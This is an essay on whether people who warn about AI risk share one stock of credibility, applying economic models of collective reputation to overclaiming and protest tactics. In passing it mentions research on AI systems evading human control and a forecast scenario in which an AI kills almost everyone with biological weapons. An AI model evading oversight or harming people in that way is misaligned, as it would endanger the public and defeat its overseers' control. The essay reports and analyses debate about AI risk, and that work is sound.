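# The shared reputation of people who warn about AI risk

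## Who warns about AI risk and what "AI doomer" covers

A small circle of writers has warned for two decades that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, prominent scientists, company executives and street campaigners took up the warning. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, what governments should do about it and how far protest may go. But audiences often judge them together, usually as "AI doomers". This raises the question of whether they share one stock of credibility that any of them can deplete at the others' expense, as one fishing fleet can deplete a shared fishery.

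### The people and organisations

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, credits two academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with leading the warnings in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. (So does Yann LeCun, who shared it with them and has spent years calling their fears overblown.)

Other warnings come from inside the companies that build the technology. Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly, and co-founded its rival Anthropic; critics call him a hypocrite for building what he warns about. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over his fears in a viral post. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, noted that he had reportedly worked there for only weeks or months. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's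 work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

Several institutes also warn about AI risk. The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised a widely publicised open letter in March 2023. The former Anthropic engineer Jeffrey Ladish launched Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control and explains the results to policymakers. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts. In one ending of its best-known forecast, "AI 2027", an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

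Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book from this camp, makes that argument.

The campaign groups disagree about whether to break the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) describes PauseAI as a network of local organisations that stages small, lawful protests outside company offices. Its protests have since grown. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026 at around 1,000. ControlAI runs advertising campaigns instead of demonstrations, and it persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on extinction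 risk. Stop AI, which split from PauseAI over illegal protest, blocks doors. Three of its members were arrested at OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and one of them later went on hunger strike outside an AI company. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail for blocking OpenAI's headquarters. She was sentenced to 14 days (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026), and her supporters call her the "Rosa Parks of AI" (IBTimes UK, *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

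People who warn about AI risk are hard to rank from moderate to radical because they differ on at least three scales, and a person's place on one is a poor guide to their place on the others.

| Actor | How likely is catastrophe? | What do they ask for? | How do they press for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (2024) | Stronger regulation | Interviews, private talks with officials |
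| Dario Amodei | 25% (2025) | More scrutiny of all AI companies, his own included | Public warnings while building AI |
| Max Tegmark | Above 90% (2025) | In 2023, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Open letters, grants to video makers |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | An end to the race towards superintelligence | Books and argument |
| PauseAI | A possible existential risk | A temporary pause in training the most powerful systems | Lawful protest |
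| Stop AI | "AI will kill us all" | No human-level AI at all | Blockades, hunger strikes |

The percentages are the speakers' own public estimates. They are only roughly comparable, because people mean different outcomes by "catastrophe" and have different periods in mind. Even so, the table clearly shows that people who give similar warnings can differ in what they ask for and in whom they support or criticise. Tegmark's estimate is close to Yudkowsky's, yet the letter he organised asked for only a six-month pause. Stop AI has attacked Yudkowsky on social media, although his claims are about as alarming as its own. One of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, Émile Torres, is a leading critic of the whole AI safety field. ControlAI takes a polite, parliamentary approach, but its published plan devotes more than 500 words to criticising the field's main funder.

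People's claims about AI risk and their tactics often differ in how radical they are. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found that AI safety advocates were much more willing to express urgency than to consider drastic measures. People can also join a disruptive protest without making extreme claims. On 20 October 2026 a coalition held a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Evitable, a group concerned with society-wide AI risks, National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate activists of the Sunrise Movement. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that protesters at the Bay Area rally also asked Congress for more thoughtful regulation. A nurse can want a freeze without believing that AI will kill anyone. Calling someone "radical" is therefore unclear unless one specifies whether the word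 describes their claim, policy demand or tactic.

### What "AI doomer" means

The word "doomer" predates the debate over AI. By 2008 it was common on internet forums whose members expected society to collapse once oil production declined. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a young man who has stopped trying. A year later, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in an essay that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay brought the word to general readers. In most of these settings, it suggested despair.

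Despair is a bad fit for people who lobby parliaments. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer by specialists and volunteers who work on AI risk, separates three views that can earn someone the label:

- Extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent. Many AI researchers hold this view, and so do the heads of some AI companies.
- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth fighting. This is Yudkowsky's position.
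- Extinction is inevitable, so there is no point in trying.

Hardly anyone in the AI debate holds the last of these views, which is the one the word's history suggests. People also apply "doomer" to the fear that AI will put artists out of work and, confusingly, to the belief that AI will remain unimpressive.

Journalists have applied the term "AI doomer" to different people. In November 2023, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* used it for "a cadre of critics" who claimed that AI would soon kill everyone. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* opened its list of doomers with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and accused him of "panic marketing". By 2026 eNCA was listing Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and Yudkowsky under the heading "The doomers". In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported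 that Altman's company, OpenAI, was among the backers of super PACs (American political funds with no spending limit) that call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

Many people called AI doomers dislike the label. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, reports that many prefer to call themselves AI safety advocates. Some of their objections concern accuracy. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose argument had never depended on a near-term forecast, answered that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". When Transformer described the protest groups as "anti-AI", PauseAI's supporters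 similarly objected that many members think of themselves as techno-optimists and oppose only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do whatever people can do.

Another objection is that the label makes it harder for people to change their minds. Someone who says "I put the chance of extinction at 30%" can revise that estimate when new evidence appears, but "doomer" identifies a person with a tribe, which is harder to abandon. The word also came from outside the group, often as mockery, and people don't agree on who qualifies. When one objector asked a few people at a party what it meant, they gave different definitions.

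Critics who risk being rude by writing "doomer" can fairly reply that they lack a good alternative. "AI pessimist" also describes scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are gloomy about AI but scathing about extinction warnings. "AI safety" was once the group's own name, but using it now risks being inaccurate. Yudkowsky came to think that tamer research had taken the name over and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which few people adopted. AISafety.info concedes that no alternative has gained traction. It offers a scale by Rob Bensinger, which runs from "AGI risk fractionalists", who put the risk below 2%, through the "AGI-wary" (2–20%) and the "AGI-alarmed" (20–80%), to the "AGI-grim" (above 80%). The scale is precise but unlikely to appear in headlines. It deliberately leaves out policy, because "doomer" tends to conflate how likely someone thinks extinction is with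 what they want done about AI.

Three related labels cause similar confusion. "AI safety" is a field whose boundaries are disputed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) objects that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing algorithm isn't a safety issue for the people it harms. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker instead separates AI safety from AI doom, and places the blogger Scott Alexander, who has estimated the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, in the second category. "Effective altruist" refers to a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. It supplies much of the AI safety field's funding, but it is a social network and a moral outlook, and both Stop AI and ControlAI are hostile to parts of it. "Decel", short for "decelerationist",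 is the accelerationists' insult for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, whatever the reason. People on the other side use insulting labels too, as in the title *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026).

### Credibility as a commons

Most people who hear a warning about AI know little about the person giving it, so they rely on their beliefs about similar people, which they base on how those people have behaved before. This is *collective reputation*, and the economist Jean Tirole built a formal theory of it. A collective reputation is a *reputation commons* when separate actors share it and the conduct of one changes how audiences judge the rest.

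The word "commons" comes from the study of natural resources. A *common-pool resource*, such as an ocean fishery, is hard to keep people out of, and each fish one boat catches leaves one fewer for the others. A *public good*, such as street lighting, is just as hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves as much for everyone else.

People who warn about AI risk can benefit from each other's credibility without using it up. If a minister agrees to meet PauseAI because Hinton's Nobel Prize made the subject respectable, Hinton loses nothing. The danger is *free-riding*: everyone benefits from the shared reputation, but too few people do the dull work of checking forecasts and correcting errors that maintains it. Overclaiming does use up credibility, much as fishing depletes a shared stock, and leaves less for everyone else.

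When someone overclaims, the audience becomes less willing to believe the next warning, or to spend an hour hearing it out. The incentive is the same one that leads to overfishing, because whoever overclaims keeps the gain while the whole group shares the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations warn about AI and a busy legislator cannot tell them apart. One of them publishes an inflated claim and gains 3 units of attention from the headlines. When the claim is discredited, the legislator trusts all ten a little less, and each loses 1 unit. The organisation that overclaimed is still 2 units ahead, while the ten together are 7 behind.

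The result changes if the legislator knows which organisation made the claim and holds only that organisation responsible. The organisation then bears the full loss of 10 units, ends up 7 units worse off, and has good reason to be careful. *Traceability* is how well an audience can connect a statement with the particular person or organisation behind it. *Spillover* is the change in how people judge group members who had no part in the act.

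Coxon's resignation shows how quickly a warning can become hard to trace to the person who made it. He posted under his own name, but two weeks later Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, introduced him as "a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher" without naming him. Hubinger's sentence about killing all humans appeared on Irreplaceable's page as an advertisement for the walkout. Within a week of the resignation, Tenbarge wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, attributed the doomsaying to chief executives. None of these pieces measures a change in anyone's opinion, so they illustrate how spillover could happen but do not prove that it did.

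The comparison with a fishery is inexact in several ways. A warner who turns out to be right, or who wins a Nobel Prize, can add to the whole group's credibility, whereas no boat adds fish to the sea by fishing well. Outsiders also matter more, and can make a reputation collapse even when no member has abused it. Some companies and politicians gain when the public stops believing AI warnings, while fishing crews rarely face an enemy who profits from an empty sea. Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI, and Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traced much of the autumn 2026 campaign against AI safety groups to industry insiders and political organisations.

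People who warn about AI risk may also have more than one shared reputation, depending on the audience. Wennerberg went to a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and asked why activists who fear extinction and activists who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Those listeners already had little faith in extinction warnings to lose, and a blockade that alienates a minister might have impressed them.

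In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement on extinction risk that Altman signed, hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him soon afterwards, when an earlier remark surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to AI risk was to burn down AI labs. Sherman lost his job, but it is harder to tell how much such a remark harms others who warn about AI risk, such as the Center, Hinton, or a PauseAI volunteer who had never heard of him.

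## Economic models of a shared reputation

Economists first modelled shared reputations to explain corruption, and later applied similar ideas to apples, wine and fast-food chains. Their models are useful for thinking about AI warnings because a modeller has to specify what the audience can observe and who suffers when a member behaves badly. Depending on these assumptions, a shared name can make everyone careless or make people more careful than they would be alone.

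### Trust, distrust and "original sin"

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, asked why officials in some countries stay corrupt for generations while officials elsewhere stay clean. He argued that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders know something, but not everything, about how each member has behaved. For example, an editor who knew the full record of everyone who warns about AI risk could ignore the group's reputation. If the editor could learn nothing about individuals, he or she would treat them all alike, and none of them would gain anything by being careful.

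His model has agents, who supply a service, and principals, who decide how far to trust them. Here, an agent can be an advocate who warns about AI, and a principal can be an editor. In each period, every advocate meets a new editor, who can print the advocate's claim as it stands (the trusting option) or next to a rebuttal (the guarded option). The editor's payoff is highest from trusting a sound claim (H) and lowest from trusting an inflated one (D). The guarded option yields h for a sound claim and d for an inflated one, with H > h > d > D. Advocates get B from being trusted and a smaller benefit, b, from guarded treatment. Overclaiming brings them an extra G either way.

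In Tirole's model, honest agents never cheat, dishonest agents always cheat, and opportunists cheat when they gain from it. If the agents are advocates and cheating is overclaiming, an editor can't see which type an advocate is and knows only part of the advocate's record. The more often an advocate has overclaimed, the more likely the editor is to find out, but each further overclaim raises that probability by less. An advocate who has already overclaimed therefore risks less by doing it again, and Tirole proves that opportunists who find it worthwhile to start will keep going.

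As an example with invented numbers, suppose 30% of advocates are honest, 10% are dishonest and 60% are opportunists. Each has a 90% chance of staying in the field for another period, and a newcomer replaces anyone who leaves. An editor has a 50% chance of recognising someone who has overclaimed before, however often they have done it. The editor loses three times as much from misplaced trust as they gain from well-placed trust, so they trust only advocates who are at least 75% likely to be sound.

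Suppose the opportunists behave. The only bad advocates with clean-looking records are then the dishonest ones who are new or lucky. They make up about 5.5% of the field, against 90% who are sound. An advocate with a clean record is therefore 94% likely to be sound, and editors trust them. That trust gives opportunists something to protect. They stay honest as long as

G < xδ(B − b)

where x is the chance of discovery and δ is what a benefit one period from now is worth to them today, allowing for the chance that they will have left by then. If x is 0.5, δ is 0.855 and trust is worth 1 more than guarded treatment, the right-hand side is 0.43. A gain of G = 0.4 isn't enough to tempt them.

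Now suppose that all the opportunists overclaim. An advocate with a clean record is only 44% likely to be sound, so editors are guarded with everyone. A clean record then brings no benefit, and opportunists have no reason to keep one. With the same people and payoffs, distrust sustains itself just as trust did before. The trusted outcome can exist only if editors catch enough overclaimers to make honesty worthwhile, but if they catch too many, a clean record becomes good evidence of soundness and the distrusted outcome can't exist.

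So accusing people of exaggeration can help cause it. If editors become convinced that "doomers" exaggerate, opportunists who warn about AI risk lose their reason not to. Tirole points out that theories of discrimination have a similar structure: when employers assume that a minority's workers are unskilled and can test skill only roughly, those workers gain less from training.

A single bad period can permanently move a group from trust to distrust. If the gain from overclaiming is enormous for one period, perhaps because a new product has made every newspaper want a frightening quotation, all the opportunists overclaim. When the gain falls back to 0.4, they continue, for the reason given above. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but an editor can't tell them from older advocates who overclaimed and were never caught. Even if every new opportunist behaved perfectly from then on, only 53%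 of advocates with clean records would be sound in the next period. That share would reach 73% in the sixth period and pass the editor's threshold of 75% only in the seventh.

A new opportunist therefore faces six periods without trust, whatever they do. Overclaiming through those six periods is worth 1.68 in today's terms. The trust this puts at risk, which could return in the seventh period at the earliest, is worth at most 1.35, so they overclaim. Their arrival hasn't improved the field, so the next newcomers also face six periods without trust and make the same choice. Tirole calls this the elders' "original sin", and in his model it persists long after the elders have gone.

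This result requires slow turnover, because otherwise the stained generation would leave before the newcomers gave up. It also requires that editors can't tell how long someone has been around. An editor who knows that Geoffrey Hinton began his public warnings after ChatGPT appeared has no reason to hold a failed forecast from 2010 against him. Tirole called the lasting damage an example, not a general law. He showed that a crackdown lasting one period can fail to restore trust, but his published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), gives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

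Tirole also considered groups that can expel members. Someone who buys a car knows the maker's name but not who tightened the bolts, so the buyer can't punish a careless worker, but the firm can fire them. A job at a well-regarded firm is worth more, so the threat of losing it is stronger, and the firm's good reputation helps sustain the conduct that earned it. The Center for AI Safety could likewise part ways with John Sherman, but nobody can expel anyone from the set of people whom newspapers call doomers. Expulsion therefore protects the reputations of organisations much better than the shared reputation of everyone who warns about AI.

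### Why care falls as the group grows

Tirole didn't ask whether the size of the group matters. Winfree and McCluskey, in *Collective Reputation and Quality* (2005), made it the central question, and treated reputation as a common-property resource like a fishery. Their N firms sell a product under one name. Buyers can't tell which firm made what, so there is no traceability. They learn about quality only after they buy, and they judge the next purchase by the group's reputation, R, which follows the group's average quality with a lag:

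dR/dt = k(average quality − R)

Reputation rises when the average is above R and falls when it is below. The constant k is how fast buyers learn. Each firm sells one unit at a price p(R) that rises with reputation, and pays a cost c(q) that rises with its own quality q. It chooses q to maximise the sum of all future profits p(R) − c(q), discounted at rate r.

To find what a firm will choose, consider a small and brief improvement in its quality while the other firms hold theirs steady.

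1. Raising quality by a small amount ε for a short time dt costs the firm c′(q)·ε·dt, where c′(q) is the cost of one more unit of quality.
2. The group's average rises by only ε/N, because the firm is one of N. Reputation therefore rises by k·ε·dt/N.
3. That gain fades as buyers update on later products. After a time t, a fraction e^(−kt) of it remains, and discounting shrinks its present value by a further e^(−rt).
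4. Each unit of reputation adds p′(R) to the price. Adding up the discounted gains over all future time gives p′(R)·ε·dt·k/[N(r + k)].
5. The firm keeps improving until the extra cost equals the extra gain, which happens when

c′(q) = p′(R) · k / [N(r + k)]

The number of firms, N, appears only on the right-hand side because a firm pays the whole cost of its own care but receives only 1/N of the benefit. The other firms share the rest.

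In a simple case, p(R) = R, c(q) = q²/2, r = 0.1 and k = 0.5. Then p′(R) = 1 and c′(q) = q, so each firm acting separately chooses q = 0.83/N, which is about 0.17 with five firms and 0.04 with twenty. If the firms could decide together, they would count the benefit to all N of them, so the N would cancel and each would choose 0.83. A quality of 1 would give the best long-run payoff, but they would choose less because they pay for quality now and gain the reputation later.

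Suppose five firms start at the joint optimum and one of them drops to 0.17. It saves 0.33 in costs, but the group's reputation eventually falls by 0.13, which lowers every firm's price by the same amount. The careless firm ends up 0.20 better off per period, and each of the other four ends up 0.13 worse off. Each firm is therefore tempted to drop, but if all five do, everyone's payoff falls from 0.49 to 0.15.

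| Number of firms | Quality each chooses | Long-run payoff to each, per period | Quality according to the published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or a group that acts as one | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The last column comes from the condition that Winfree and McCluskey published, p′(R) = (1 + rN/k)·c′(q). It rests on a slip. Firms in their model can adjust quality as reputation changes, so each firm has to work out how the others would respond if R moved. Once everything has settled down, every firm's quality equals R. Winfree and McCluskey infer from this that the others' quality moves one-for-one with R, in other words that its slope is one. But quality equals R only at that single resting point, and a curve can pass through a point at any slope. In the example the slope is zero. An extra unit of reputation is always worth the same,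 so if the other firms ignore the current level of R, a firm's best reply is to ignore it too. (A slope of one would also mean that a dented reputation never recovered, since every firm would lower its quality to match the dent.)

Quality falls as N grows under either formula, but the slip makes the problem look milder than it is. Later in the article, Winfree and McCluskey consider one firm that cheats while the rest hold their quality fixed, and the condition they obtain agrees with the one derived above.

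Their real-world case is the Washington apple. An earlier study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro used market data from July 1996 to November 1999 and found that the state's apples had a good but declining reputation. Growers collectively stood to gain if nobody passed off last year's stored fruit as fresh, and the industry lobbied for a state law that generally banned such sales after 1 October. One packing company, Evans Fruit, sued to overturn the law, and in September 2002 a judge ruled in the company's favour. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because the decline could have other causes. For example, the state's grading system rewarded colour, shape and size but gave little weight to taste.

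When the model is applied to AI warnings, "quality" is care in public claims, "price" is the hearing that warnings get, and "cost" is the attention or candour that an advocate gives up by being careful. A hedged forecast makes a duller headline, and an advocate who privately expects disaster may have to hold back part of what they think. The model then implies that if a legislator can't tell twenty organisations apart, those organisations have little reason to check their claims.

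The analogy is imperfect because people who buy a bad apple find out when they bite it, whereas a prediction of extinction can't be confirmed in time to improve anyone's reputation, and more modest forecasts about AI may take years to check. Slow learning weakens the incentive to be careful even without free-riding. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.05, an organisation that shares its reputation with no one would choose quality of 0.33 instead of 0.83.

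The firms in the model all sell the same amount, but advocates differ in how much of the audience's attention they get. The model is easy to adjust for this. If one advocate accounts for half of what an audience hears about AI risk, then half of the reputational damage from that advocate's mistakes falls on them, and they would choose 0.42 in the example. An advocate with 1% of the audience's attention would choose less than 0.01. On this reasoning, the more attention advocates get, the more reason they have to be careful. But these shares can change, and an obscure advocate who says something wild enough may get a large share of the attention for a week.

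### Advocates who care about each other's success

Apple growers want to maximize their own profit. People who warn about AI usually say that they want to prevent a catastrophe, so it shouldn't matter to them whose warning succeeds. That goal gives them very different incentives from the growers.

Suppose each member counts a gain to any other member as worth a fraction w of the same gain to themselves. When w is 0 they are like the growers, and when w is 1 they are indifferent between a minister listening to them and a minister listening to a colleague. A bit of extra care brings the same small benefit to every member. The member who takes the care used to count that benefit once. Now they count it once for themselves and w times for each of the other N − 1, which multiplies the quality they choose by 1 + w(N − 1). In the example:

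q = 0.83 × [1 + w(N − 1)] / N

With twenty members and w = 0.1, quality is 0.12, which is three times what selfish members would choose but still far below the 0.83 that the group would choose together. Quality rises to 0.44 when w = 0.5 and reaches 0.83 when w = 1.

Traceability works in the same way. Suppose half of the hearing an advocate gets depends on their own record and half on the group's. In the example, twenty entirely selfish advocates would then choose 0.44. They would choose the same value if audiences couldn't tell them apart but each advocate cared half as much about the others as about themselves. So a group can manage with rather selfish members if audiences can tell them apart, or with audiences that can't if its members care enough about each other.

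Free-riding vanishes when w is 1, because someone who fully shares the group's goal already counts the harm that an inflated claim does to everyone else. This is a problem for explanations of careless AI warnings that compare advocates with fishing crews. If advocates who fully share the goal still overuse the group's reputation, something other than free-riding must be responsible.

Organisations that warn about AI risk may share the goal of reducing it less fully than they say. Even when they agree about the danger, they compete for donations, staff and airtime, and a director who sincerely wants to prevent a disaster may also want to meet the payroll. They may also misjudge the effects of their actions, as in the unilateralist's curse, where whoever most overestimates the value of a step is the one who takes it. Better incentives would help with competition for money but do little to prevent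 sincere mistakes.

### When sharing a name makes people more careful

Many producers can share a name without becoming careless. More than 16,000 growers and 300 houses use the Champagne label, as Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024) point out in *Collective Quality*, and it is probably the most famous wine in the world. Several groups of economists have tried to explain how such names survive, and their different explanations work under different conditions.

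One explanation for shared reputations is that a small producer can't build a reputation alone because too few people have tried its product. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, modelled firms that decide once whether to invest in quality and then sell in two periods. Buyers in the second period know whether a lone firm's first product was good. If the firm belongs to a brand, they know instead how many of the brand's products were good, which gives them more information.

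In their numerical example, investment costs 0.14 and raises the chance of a good product from 40% to 95%, but only ten of the forty firms are capable of benefiting from it. A capable firm on its own would gain about 0.12 from investing, so it doesn't invest. In a brand of two to five capable firms, each would gain more than 0.14, so they all invest. The gain is largest, at 0.19, in a brand of three. In a larger brand, one firm's failure has too little effect on what buyers think, so firms free-ride instead of investing.

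The argument holds only if investment makes a big difference to quality and the group is small. It also depends on who the members are. In the model, a brand's founder can recognise capable firms, and the published version, *Collective brands* (2018), concerns firms of the same type. Fishman and colleagues cite some evidence consistent with the argument. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Lünser, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all the sellers than when buyers knew only the record of the seller they were dealing with, but average quality declined as the number of sellers rose. Castriota and Delmastro found that the reputation of Italian wine brands increased with the number of bottles produced and decreased with the number of producers.

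Five forecasters who publish under one name could benefit in this way, since a joint record of thirty predictions is more informative than five separate records of six. "AI doomers" fit the model poorly because there are many of them, no founder chose them, and they differ in what they claim and how carefully they claim it.

Sharing a name can also encourage people to keep making an effort after they have proved themselves. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) gives the example of two drivers at a limousine company. Suppose that only a competent driver who makes an effort can give a good ride, and that customers see the last two reviews. A driver who works under his own name and has just given a good ride has proved that he is competent. Another good ride can't improve the next customer's opinion of him, so he is tempted to make less effort. If the company hides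 the drivers' names, customers know only that at least one of the two is competent. Another good ride still raises their opinion, which gives him a reason to keep trying.

The drawback of a shared name is that each driver can leave the other to maintain its reputation. Neeman and colleagues find that sharing helps on balance if the drivers are impatient enough, because the benefit comes with the next customer, while the temptation to free-ride concerns later ones. The effect also depends on customers' initial opinion of drivers. Sharing helps if that opinion was high and a good ride proves competence, or if it was low and a bad ride proves incompetence. A driver whose failure might have been his colleague's still has a reputation worth repairing, while one who has failed under his own name has little reason to keep trying. With more drivers, sharing is better in fewer cases.

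By this argument, a celebrated scientist might be more careful as one of several voices than as the sole authority, and a forecaster who had failed publicly might try harder if audiences remembered only that someone in the group had been wrong. Both effects are plausible for a team of two or three, but in a crowd of dozens, one person's care would barely affect the group's reputation, as in the apple model.

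Fleckinger and colleagues show that a good deal depends on which kind of news gets out. Their producers differ in how costly they find it to make something good. Call that cost θ, and let a good product be worth 1 and a bad one nothing. In what they call a friendly environment, experts identify a good product with probability e and never expose a bad one. An identified product sells for 1, and everything else sells for the group's reputation, μ. A producer who makes a good product expects e + (1 − e)μ − θ. One who doesn't gets μ. Making it well is worthwhile if

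θ ≤ e(1 − μ)

A high reputation therefore weakens the incentive, because producers who do nothing already sell at a good price. Free-riders lower μ, which makes the efficient producers more eager to stand out. In a hostile environment, experts expose bad products with probability e and never identify good ones. Exposed products sell for nothing, so good work is profitable if θ ≤ eμ. A high reputation strengthens the incentive in this environment, since members have more to lose. Tirole's model is of this second kind.

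Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and e is two-thirds. When only good news gets out, producers judged individually make good products 45% of the time on average, and a shared name raises this to 50%. When only bad news gets out, individual reputations can keep as many as 67% of producers doing good work, compared with 50% under a shared name. If good and bad news are equally likely to get out, 67% do good work whether or not they share a name.

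AI warnings look closer to the bad-news case. A forecast with a date can fail in public, and an old remark can surface, as Sherman's did. Success is much harder to see, because if a warning helps people avert a catastrophe, nothing happens. Advocates can win public credit by correctly predicting smaller, earlier developments, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, and the more of them do so, the friendlier the environment becomes. But Fleckinger and colleagues find that groups tend to break up even in a friendly environment. The most efficient producers leave because they would earn more under their own names, and then the next most efficient do the same, unless the group pays them to stay.

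The last explanation concerns someone who contributes to everything sold under the name. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) models businesses such as McDonald's, where a meal depends on both the local outlet (a "local player") and the company behind all the outlets (the "global player"). Customers who judge the chain by its combined record can more easily detect slack at headquarters, because it affects every outlet. But when one outlet lets its kitchen get dirty, the whole chain shares the damage to its reputation.

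In their model, a single name is worth having only if there is a global player, everyone is patient enough and the chain isn't too large. The outlets must also receive a larger share of the revenue than of the costs, to offset the temptation to free-ride. With four products, the best arrangement is four separate names if the players are impatient, two names for two products each if they are moderately patient, and one name if they are very patient. If there are only local players, separate names are always better.

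People who warn about AI have no headquarters. The nearest equivalent is a large funder that supports many organisations. Such a funder would have good reason to worry about the whole field's reputation. But no funder is involved in every warning, and some of the loudest campaigners are openly hostile to the field's main funder.

### Disagreement about what counts as quality

In all of these models, buyers and sellers agree about which product is better, and sellers who cheat know that they are cheating. People who warn about AI don't share this kind of agreement about which warnings are better, and none of the models captures the effects of their disagreement.

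Even if two advocates each care about the other's success as much as their own (w = 1), both can work hard to maintain the shared reputation and believe the other is depleting it. Suppose one thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. She believes that being careful in public claims means saying so plainly, and that colleagues who talk about "serious risks that deserve attention" are understating the danger and will look evasive when the public finds out what they really think. The other puts the risk at 10%. He believes that her inflated claims use up everyone's credibility and that his own measured language restores it.

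Unlike free-riding, this conflict gets worse when people care more about the group. In the apple model, a higher w moves everyone towards the same best outcome, but here it makes her speak more bluntly and him more cautiously. They can put twice as much effort into improving the group's average tone without changing it. An outsider who saw only the conflict might conclude that one of them was selfish, and they might conclude the same about each other.

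The two advocates disagree partly about audiences, such as whether legislators stop listening to people who predict extinction or ignore people who don't sound worried. Evidence can help with that. The rest of their disagreement is about AI itself and about whether an advocate should ever say less than they believe. Winfree and McCluskey propose minimum standards and retaliation against firms that cheat. The two advocates would have to settle these questions before using those remedies, because they would need to agree on what the standard is.

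## The case for restraint

Most of the people who ask AI campaigners to hold back share their worry about the technology. They object to blockades, sweeping claims and unrelated political opinions because they think these harm other advocates, including some who have spent years earning officials' trust.

### Blame that spreads to the experts

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and PauseAI's campaigns were growing. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht urged funders and expert organisations to keep well away from popular campaigning.

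He expects a popular movement to go wrong even if its members mean well. Arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw a crowd, so organisers will have to appeal to anger about jobs, data centres and inequality, and keep their claims very simple. Supporters then become attached to a particular demand, and changing it feels like betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so it's hard to convince a crowd that a new demand serves the old goal.

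Organisers also can't control everyone who turns up. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* made this point in late 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a member of Stop AI had allegedly made.

Leicht thinks expert organisations will get the blame for a movement's worst moments. Few outsiders can tell the field's factions apart, so they will judge it by what they see most, and protests are much more visible than policy papers. Opponents will encourage the confusion, and if the same donors pay for the protesters and the experts, they can also point to that financial link. His precedent is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor whose exchange collapsed in 2022. Leicht says the affair badly damaged AI safety, even though visible protests tend to get more coverage. That comparison is hard to accept,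 because Bankman-Fried's fraud was front-page news around the world, and a scandal of that size is a poor guide to the damage a rowdy protest would do.

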